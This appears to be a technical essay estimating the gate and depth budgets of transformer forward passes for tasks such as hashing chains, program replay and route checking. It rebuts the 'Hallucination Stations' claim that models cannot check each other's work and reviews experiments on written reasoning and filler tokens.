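| Hash the text with SHA-256 | 95,000 | 9 million | 94 million |

The first four tasks have logarithmic depth, so an input 1,000 times as long adds only a few dozen levels. They would fit even in Gemma 3 1B, which has about 20,000 levels. Checking a resolution proof or a satisfying assignment would also fit, since each takes around 50 levels.

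The last two tasks fit at 1,000 tokens but not at 100,000. At 100,000 tokens, hashing needs only one five-billionth of the gate budget but about 30 times as many levels as the model has. Because it processes blocks one after another, it can't use the enormous width of a forward pass.

The 100-million-step replay fails in the same way. Its gate count came close to the budget, but it needs 10 billion levels of depth, at around 100 per step. Putting a complete record of the run in the prompt would remove most of that depth, but the record would take 60 billion bits, which is thousands of times too long to fit.

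### The longest chain that fits

If each step of a task needs the previous step's result and no shortcut exists, the maximum number of steps a forward pass can perform is its depth budget divided by the depth of one step.

In repeated hashing, each step applies SHA-256 to the previous 256-bit result. The shallow circuit for one block has about 1,500 Boolean levels. *Estimating the cost of generic quantum pre-image attacks on SHA-2 and SHA-3* (2016) notes that message expansion can run in parallel with the 64 rounds, so only the rounds add to the depth.

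A round takes three levels with Sheffield and colleagues' 32-bit gates. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) gives the formulas. The hardest part of a round to shorten is a function that picks each bit from word *f* or word *g*, depending on the matching bit of a third word, *e*. It splits into one part that depends on *e* and *f* and another that depends on *e* and *g*. The first level computes both parts and adds the rotated copies of *e* to one of them. The second level adds the two parts together, and the third adds everything the circuit could prepare in advance. A block has 64 rounds and needs one final addition, so it takes 3 × 64 + 1 = 193 levels.

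With 65,536 words of memory, a program step takes about 100 levels of Boolean gates or about 45 levels of 32-bit gates. Each step finds a word in memory twice, and each time takes 17 of the 45 levels, one to compare the address and 16 to combine the results.

| Model | Hashes, 32-bit gates | Hashes, Boolean gates | Program steps, 32-bit gates | Program steps, Boolean gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
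| Gemma 3 1B | 10 | 13 | 43 | 200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88 | 200 | 380 | 3,000 |
| Closed frontier model | 47 | 60 | 200 | 900 |

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the 32-bit columns use the upper figure of 17,000 levels.

Counting in 32-bit gates and counting in Boolean gates give nearly the same number of hashes, except for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its normalisation loops consist of divisions, each of which takes one 32-bit gate but many Boolean levels. Sheffield and colleagues would accept leaving out these loops, which couldn't compute a hash anyway. Doing so reduces the count from 88 hashes to 66.

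The gap is wider for program steps because a 32-bit gate speeds up arithmetic far more than it does memory lookups. A tree that combines 65,536 words has 16 levels with either kind of gate. If neither kind of gate allows a shortcut, the smaller number is the limit.

The same model has enough gates to replay much longer programs than its depth allows. *Monitoring in the Dark* (2025) describes secure computation with a circuit that runs once per clock cycle, where the effective size is the gates per cycle times the number of cycles. At 15 million gates per step, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gate budget for 100,000 tokens covers about 270 billion steps, but its depth covers a few thousand at most. If the program were known in advance, a circuit could omit the parts of the processor that a given step doesn't use, as *ARM2GC* (2019) does in secure computation, but a checker that reads the program in its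 prompt can't do this.

The assumption that no shortcut exists is a strong one. Suppose the program only follows pointers in a fixed table of 65,536 entries, where each entry gives the number of the next. Doing a million lookups one after another would take about 21 million Boolean levels. But a circuit can compute, for every entry at once, where two steps lead, then four, then eight. Twenty such rounds cover a million steps, with about 420 levels and 3 × 10¹² gates. This fits easily within both budgets, so the length of a computation alone doesn't determine its depth. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for repeated hashing.

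Trained models may also fail to use a shortcut that exists. *Ceiling of a Task* trained small transformers to multiply long sequences of elements from a 60-element group. The products can be combined in a tree, like the tables of a finite automaton. Without written steps, a two-layer model got the running product right for about 8 elements, a four-layer model for about 30, and an eight-layer model for about 110. If the models had used the tree fully, doubling the layers should have roughly squared the length, from 8 to 64 to 4,096.

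The prompt can also supply the intermediate results. If it includes every hash in a chain, a circuit can check all the links in parallel, at a depth of little more than 1,500. A million tokens hold about 66,000 hashes, and checking them takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ gates.

### When the model writes intermediate tokens

When a model writes reasoning before its verdict, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole process as one large circuit. The circuit has one copy of the forward pass for each token, and each copy receives the prompt and the tokens from all earlier copies.

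The number of gates grows more slowly than this suggests, because the copies can share nearly everything. Keys and values at earlier positions stay the same, so each new token adds only the work of its own position. Writing R tokens after a prompt of T tokens takes about as many gates as reading T + R tokens. (The model also has to score the vocabulary for every written token, which adds about 2%.)

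Each generated token adds the depth of a full forward pass, because computing it requires the previous token, which is available only after the last layer. The next table shows this for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a 1,000-token prompt, leaving out the 2%.

| Tokens written before the verdict | Gates | k for the original 17,000 bits | Boolean levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.91 | 3 × 10⁵ |
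| 9,000 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4.16 | 3 × 10⁹ |
| 99,000 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 4.40 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 999,000 | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 4.67 | 3 × 10¹¹ |

Filling the context with reasoning multiplies the gates by about 1,500 and the depth by a million. The extra gates make little difference to which tasks fit, since k rises by less than one. The extra depth brings the 100-million-step replay, which needs 10 billion levels, within the depth budget.

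But the depth figure is too high for many chains, because only 17 bits pass from one pass to the next. A 256-bit hash needs at least 16 tokens. If the model computes 200 hashes per pass, it has to write out the last one over 16 passes before it can continue, which averages 12.5 hashes per token. Writing 999,000 tokens then covers about 12 million hashes instead of 200 million. A program replay has the same problem because later passes need every change to the registers and memory. A complete record takes about 600 bits per step, or 36 tokens, so a million tokens cover only about 28,000 steps. A model would have to write a much more compact record to replay 100 million steps.

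A model that feeds back a vector instead of a token avoids this bottleneck. *Ceiling of a Task* notes that such a vector can carry far more bits, which may reduce the number of steps, though longer inputs still need more of them. Sheffield and colleagues' measure counts only the longest stretch between readable tokens, so written reasoning leaves it unchanged, while hidden vectors multiply it by the number of steps.

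The extra depth also depends on the model choosing the tokens itself. Filler tokens, whose content is fixed in advance, add gates but no depth, because the model can process them all in one pass. In the experiments with the group of 60 elements, models that wrote out each running product solved problems of every length up to 128. When the experimenters replaced the written products with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models that wrote only some of the running products also did no better than guessing.

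Larger models show a similar drop on ordinary mathematics, although the depth those problems need is unknown. Replacing the written reasoning of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B with filler reduced its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, by 82 percentage points. Part of that drop could come from the unfamiliar input, since models don't normally answer after a page of filler.

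## Whether a gate count shows what a model can check

A model's gate budget alone doesn't show which checks the model can do. We can conclude that the model must fail at a check only if someone has proved that every circuit for that check needs more gates than the budget allows. If a small enough circuit does exist, we still need evidence that training has found weights that do the check.

### An argument that models must fail

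Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, made a widely reported argument for the first conclusion. They estimate that a model takes about N²d floating-point operations to process N tokens, where d is the length of the vector that represents each token. According to their theorem, if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, with n smaller than N, the model, or any agent built on it, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". They use O(n³) to mean that the number of steps in the task grows in proportion to n³. They count even a right answer as a hallucination if the model didn't carry out the task correctly.

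They also apply the argument to checking. To verify that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, they write, a checker has to compare it with about 10¹⁷ other routes, far more than N²d. They conclude that one agent can't in general verify another agent's work. Landymore reported the argument for the news site Futurism in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*.

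### The operation count

Sikka and Sikka measured 109,243,372,873 operations when Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, processed 17 tokens. That is 6.43 billion per token, almost exactly two for each of the 3.21 billion parameters listed on the model card in Meta's *Llama 3.2 3B Instruct AWQ*. The measured count is more than 120,000 times N²d, which is about 888,000 for 17 tokens and vectors of 3,072 numbers. The gap is also large for bigger models and longer prompts. Finn's *Inference Arithmetic* calculates 142 trillion operations for 1,024 tokens on Llama 70B, where N²d is under 9 billion.

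The estimate is too low because it leaves out the weight products. Sikka and Sikka mention an Nd² term for these products but drop it because they expect N to be much larger than d. In their own measurement, N is 17 and d is 3,072. By the formulas used earlier, the weight products in this model outnumber the attention products for inputs of up to about 33,000 tokens.

Suppose a task took N³ operations. The N²d estimate implies that the task would need more operations than the model performs once the prompt exceeded 3,072 tokens, but the actual count puts that threshold at around 200,000 tokens. The model accepts at most 128,000 tokens, so the theorem's argument wouldn't apply to this task for any prompt it accepts, even if the rest of the proof were correct.

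### What the proof establishes

The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Under this theorem, a sufficiently longer time limit always makes more problems solvable. For example, some problems are solvable in about n³ steps but not in n² steps.

The theorem's proof constructs an artificial problem whose answers differ from the output of every faster program on at least one input. The theorem doesn't identify matrix multiplication, route planning or any other familiar task as one that no faster program can solve. To show that a particular task is too large for a model, Sikka and Sikka would need a lower bound for that task, and no one has a useful one for checks like these.

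The paper's example of matrix multiplication doesn't exceed its estimate of the model's computation. A prompt that contains two n-by-n matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so if N is the number of tokens, N² is at least 4n⁴. This is larger than n³, the approximate number of operations in standard matrix multiplication, at every size. The paper also claims that a model will fail when the dimensions of the matrices exceed its vocabulary size. Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and a matrix with that many rows and columns has 16 billion entries, over 100,000 times what fits in the context.

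They also suggest giving a model any task that takes more operations than the model performs. But an instruction can specify far more operations than the answer requires. For example, adding 1 to a number a trillion times gives the same result as adding a trillion once.

The hierarchy theorem does imply a weaker limit. If a model could read prompts of any length and took about N² steps each time, it couldn't correctly predict what every program does in N³ steps. The theorem doesn't show at what length the model starts to fail, or on which programs.

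### Checking that a route is the shortest

Sikka and Sikka's travelling-salesman example mixes two checks. If someone claims that a route is at most 1,000 km long, a checker adds up 20 distances and compares the total with 1,000. The claim in their example, that no shorter route exists, is much harder to check because the route itself doesn't contain the evidence.

Even so, the checker doesn't have to compare the route with every other one. Sikka and Sikka exclude precomputed bounds, heuristics and approximations, but an exact method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 uses none of these. For each set of cities and each city in the set, it records the length of the shortest path that starts at home, visits the whole set and ends at that city. It computes each length from the results for sets with one fewer city. Many routes share the same partial paths, which the method computes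 only once.

For 20 cities this takes 19 × 18 × 2¹⁷, or about 45 million, additions and as many comparisons. With 16-bit distances and shallow adders, one addition and one comparison together take around 540 gates, so the circuit has 2.4 × 10¹⁰ gates and roughly 1,300 levels. The circuit for Gemma 3 1B on a 1,000-token prompt has over 20,000 times as many gates and about 20,000 levels. Trying all 6 × 10¹⁶ routes would take at least 10²⁰ gates, thousands of times more than even the circuit for DeepSeek-V4-Pro has on a prompt of that length.

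The example meant to show that models can't check each other's work therefore fits in a single pass of a very small model. The Held-Karp circuit doesn't exceed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's budget at 1,000 tokens until there are about 39 cities. None of this is evidence that any trained model uses Held-Karp.

### Checking another agent's work

Sikka and Sikka's general argument about agents assumes that checking a solution takes as long as finding it. In yonkeltron's thread *Hallucination Stations* on Lobsters, a forum for programmers, hwayne objects that many problems have solutions that take exponential time to find, as far as anyone knows, but only polynomial time to check. The standard example is finding an assignment that satisfies a logical formula.

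Matrix multiplication, one of Sikka and Sikka's own cases, is another counterexample. Freivalds' test checks a matrix product with far fewer multiplications than the usual way of computing it. An agent that can't multiply the matrices within its budget may still be able to check someone else's answer.

The argument is more plausible for claims that a solution is optimal and for hardware and software verification, which Sikka and Sikka also mention. A program's number of states can grow exponentially with its number of variables, and often no short certificate is known. Checking such claims may take about as much work as solving the problem. But this depends on the claim, so it doesn't support a general conclusion about agents that check other agents.

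### More than one pass

The N²d estimate is for one forward pass, but the theorem is about a model's complete response. hwayne compares this argument to saying that a processor can't sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle.

In their first example, Sikka and Sikka ask a model to list every string of k tokens drawn from a set of n. Even with two tokens there are 2ᵏ strings, but the model writes each string in separate passes, so the number of passes grows with the number of strings. They also say a model can't answer how many such strings there are. The answer is nᵏ, which repeated squaring computes in eight multiplications for n = 2 and k = 100.

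They give two reasons why reasoning tokens wouldn't help. The first is that each token still comes from a pass of limited complexity, and a single reasoning step may need more than that. But every computation consists of small steps, so a reasoning step that is too complex for one pass can be split up.

*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) presents a program that converts a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape, into a transformer. The program sets the transformer's weights so that each forward pass performs exactly one step of the machine and adds the result to the input of the next pass. One of the machines checks whether parentheses are balanced, and it takes nine passes to confirm a single pair, "()". The method is slow, but each pass is simple, and a longer input only needs more passes.

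The second reason, that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks, is sound. A million tokens hold a complete record of only about 28,000 program steps, so no model could write out a search through 10¹⁷ routes. But this limit depends on how many steps the best method takes and how compactly the model can record them, so it doesn't begin at n³.

Sikka and Sikka also cite research from Apple that found reasoning models failed at larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The puzzle takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so the solution is exponentially long, but each move is easy to compute. The number of zeros at the end of a move's binary number determines which disk moves. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, which ends in two zeros, so the third-smallest disk moves. At 10 tokens per move, a million tokens are enough to write out the solution for 16 disks.

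Whether models carry out such long procedures reliably is a separate question. Many people have criticised Apple's experiments, but Marcus argues in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that their criticisms fall short. Even if he is right, the failures would be evidence about what models have learned, because each move is well within the budget.

We can also measure directly how many tokens a task takes. *LLM Complexity* (2026) describes each task by a curve that shows how accuracy rises with the number of tokens a model may write. It ranks twelve algorithmic tasks this way, using five models from three families, and argues that worst-case running time alone doesn't adequately predict how many tokens a model needs. On two sets of more realistic problems, its measure was also more consistent across models than human difficulty ratings were.

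### A proven limit on one attention layer

There are proofs that a specific part of a transformer can't do a specific task, but they don't work by counting gates. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider function composition. The prompt lists the mother of each of n people and then the profession of each of n mothers, and asks, for example, for the profession of John's mother. They prove that a single attention layer can't answer all such questions if

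H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where H is the number of heads, d is the length of each head's output and p is the number of bits per number.

The proof treats the layer as a conversation between people who each hold part of the prompt. One knows the list of professions, another knows the list of mothers, and a third knows only that the question is about John. Each head produces a weighted average, so the list of professions can affect it only through d numbers in the weighted sum and one for the total weight. Together, the heads carry H(d + 1)p bits about the professions. The heads compute these averages before the layer has identified John's mother, so the bits would have to cover every possible mother, and a complete list takes n log₂ n bits. If fewer bits get through, there are two different lists that the third person can't tell apart, and the answer must be wrong for one of them.

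Gemma 3 1B has four heads of 256 numbers each, so at 16 bits per number the left side is 16,448 bits, and the limit applies once there are about 1,550 people. For 3,000 people, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 17.5%, averaged over all possible lists and questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 128 heads of 512 numbers each, which raises the threshold to about 66,000 people.

A Boolean circuit can do this task with two lookups, which take about 150,000 gates for 3,000 people. The layer has far more gates, and the proof would hold even if it had infinitely many, because the participants in the conversation can do unlimited computation. The layer fails because too little information reaches the right position.

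A second layer removes this obstacle, because the first can find John's mother and the second can then look up her profession. For models with many layers, Peng and colleagues have only a conditional result, which assumes an unproven but widely accepted conjecture about memory. It covers longer chains of lookups and similar tasks on large enough inputs.

### How much of the budget one task can use

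Function composition shows why a model can be unable to do a task even when its forward pass has enough gates for it. Nearly all of those gates belong to multipliers and adders in matrix products, so only the weights can be chosen, and the gates can't be rearranged into an arbitrary circuit.

A more realistic measure counts a model's possible decision points. Each feed-forward block has a row of numbers in the middle called hidden units, 6,912 of them in Gemma 3 1B. Each hidden unit is a weighted sum of the inputs followed by a nonlinear function, so it can act as a threshold gate. In Gemma, a hidden unit uses 3,456 weights, which take about 2.4 million Boolean gates.

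The next table uses a 1,000-token prompt and counts only the hidden units the model uses for each token. The last two columns give the crossover exponent k, first for Boolean gates and then for hidden units.

| Model | Boolean gates | Hidden units | Gates per unit | k, gates | k, units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 3 million | 3.46 | 1.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁸ | 8 million | 3.64 | 2.03 |
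| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 27 million | 3.91 | 2.16 |

If each hidden unit computes one gate, a task whose circuit has n² gates is about the largest that fits. This measure is rough because a hidden unit can add up more than a thousand inputs, which would take thousands of two-input gates. Tasks that involve counting therefore need fewer units than gates. The table also ignores attention, which can look up data at other positions. Gemma can do at most 104 such lookups per position, one for each head in each layer.

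Bates's transformer shows how inefficient a direct translation of a circuit can be. To move along the tape, it adds 1 to or subtracts 1 from a 7-bit position, which a Boolean adder does with 32 gates. Bates's full adder takes eight layers of weights, so a chain of seven takes 56. Each layer is a matrix at least 59 numbers wide, so the chain takes about 195,000 multiply-accumulates. If we converted this network into a circuit with constant weights, nearly all of those operations would disappear because most of the weights are 0, but in a trained model the same matrices would be full of nonzero weights.

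### Compiling a hash function

Domunco, Draguns and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks*, measured the depth of a larger computation. They used software that turns a Boolean function into layers of threshold gates, and applied it to Keccak, the function behind the hash standard SHA-3. Keccak updates a block of bits in rounds. In the compiled circuits, a round takes six layers, two to mix each bit with ten others, three for a step that combines neighbouring bits and one to add a constant. Other steps only move bits around and need no gates. The total depth is

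6 × rounds + 2

or 146 layers for the standard 24 rounds. They compiled only small versions. The one with 24 rounds has 16-bit words instead of the standard 64-bit ones, and its depth is 146, as the formula predicts.

With two-input gates, Keccak has about 154,000 gates, and each of its 24 rounds takes seven levels, so the full function has about 168 levels. Gemma 3 1B's 20,000 Boolean levels would fit 119 applications of Keccak one after another. But if each of Gemma's 26 layers evaluated one layer of the compiled circuit, the model would finish only four of the 24 rounds of a single application. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 700.

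Domunco and colleagues claim that no transformer can compute these functions with fewer layers than their circuit has. Their only argument is that one attention or feed-forward step can't evaluate more than one layer of the circuit. This doesn't rule out a different circuit with fewer layers for the same functions. They also acknowledge that the constants in their formulas come from the software they used.

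A much shallower circuit exists. Each bit after a round depends only on whether the number of ones is odd in each of three groups of 11 bits. A weighted sum can give each bit a weight of 1 in the first group, 12 in the second and 144 in the third, so that every combination of the three counts produces a different total between 0 and 1,727. One layer of 1,727 threshold gates, one for each possible total above 0, determines the total. The new bit is a weighted sum of these gates' outputs, and the next round can include that sum directly in its own weighted sum.

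Each round therefore takes one layer of threshold gates, and 24 rounds take 25 layers including the output. The layers are wide, with about 2.8 million gates each for a standard 1,600-bit block. The claim that 146 is the minimum depth is wrong. It is the depth of one particular construction, and so an upper limit on the depth that Keccak requires.

### What training finds

In all these constructions, a person or a program set the weights. Domunco and colleagues did not train any models, and they say it is an open question whether training could find such weights.

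*Ceiling of a Task* describes a case where training missed a solution that exists. The experimenters trained small transformers to multiply elements from several groups besides the one described earlier. One of these groups also has 60 elements and combines the 12 rotations of a tetrahedron with a five-hour clock. Constant-depth circuits can compute products of any length in this group. But when the trained models multiplied 128 elements without writing out steps, they were right only a quarter of the time. They had learned the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the order of the elements, which leaves four possibilities, and guessed among those.

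Lack of feedback doesn't explain this, because the training data included the correct product at every position of the sequence. The same kind of model got every answer right for a clock with 60 hours, where order never matters.

### What models answer without reasoning first

The same paper includes a test on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt names 60 orientations of an object and states which one the object starts in. It then lists 4 to 16 rotations, each with a table giving the new orientation for every old one. The model has to name the final orientation.

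Four rotations take four lookups in tables of 60 entries, or about 3,000 gates and 40 levels if the tables are at fixed positions. Qwen3-32B has over 10¹⁶ gates for a prompt of this size. Without written reasoning, none of the models got more than 3% right at any length, compared with 1.7% for guessing. With written reasoning, Qwen3-32B got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight.

The experimenters present this as confirmation that a single pass can't do long sequential computations. That doesn't explain the results for four rotations, which need almost no depth. The models also did equally badly when the rotations used the group of the 60-hour clock, for which a shallow circuit can handle any length. More likely, the models never learned to follow unfamiliar tables without writing anything down.

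Models do better on more familiar material. Four open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when experimenters replaced the models' reasoning with filler. The largest model did best. No one has calculated how large a circuit these problems need, and because the problems are public, the models may have seen some of the answers in training. We therefore can't infer from these results what fraction of the gate budget the models used.

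Another experiment shows what the final pass does when some reasoning is available. The experimenters had Qwen3-32B write out its reasoning on problems from the 2024 AIME, then cut the reasoning off and made the model answer.

| Reasoning kept | Correct answers | Answer already in the kept text |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 38% |
| 75% | 60% | 68% |

The model's accuracy roughly matched how often the answer had already appeared in the text, so the last pass seems mostly to have found it there. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points for any model on any benchmark.

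On easier tasks, models depend less on each written step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether the answers of 16 frontier models changed when one step was missing. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the answer changed in fewer than 18% of cases on sentiment classification and school mathematics. For OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, it changed in 74% to 88% of cases on five of six tasks, and in 24% on medical questions. The other steps were still there, so the experiment doesn't measure what a model can do in one pass, but it does suggest that the answer often doesn't come from the written steps.

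### Grading a written solution in one pass

Some models have to give a verdict without reasoning of their own. A process reward model, for instance, scores the steps of another model's solution during training. *Ceiling of a Task* also mentions Jev, a model that returns probabilities for all possible answers in one pass and is meant for uses such as classification and guardrails.

According to the paper, a single pass can grade a solution if each step follows from the problem and a few earlier steps by a shallow computation. The pass can then test all the steps in parallel and accept the solution if every test succeeds. If the solution leaves out a long sequential computation, the pass has to redo it and may be too shallow to do so.

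In the extreme case, the solution is just the final answer. The paper argues that any shallow checker would then also be a shallow solver. This is true when there are few possible answers. With 60 orientations, a circuit can run the checker on all 60 at once and output the one the checker accepts.

The argument fails when there are many possible answers. A circuit can check whether a 4,096-bit number is the product of two given 2,048-bit numbers with one multiplication, which takes 25 million gates. Finding the factors by trying every candidate would take more than 10⁶⁰⁰ copies of that circuit. Checking the exam timetable also takes about 25 million gates if the prompt lists the clashing pairs, however long it took someone to find a timetable that works.
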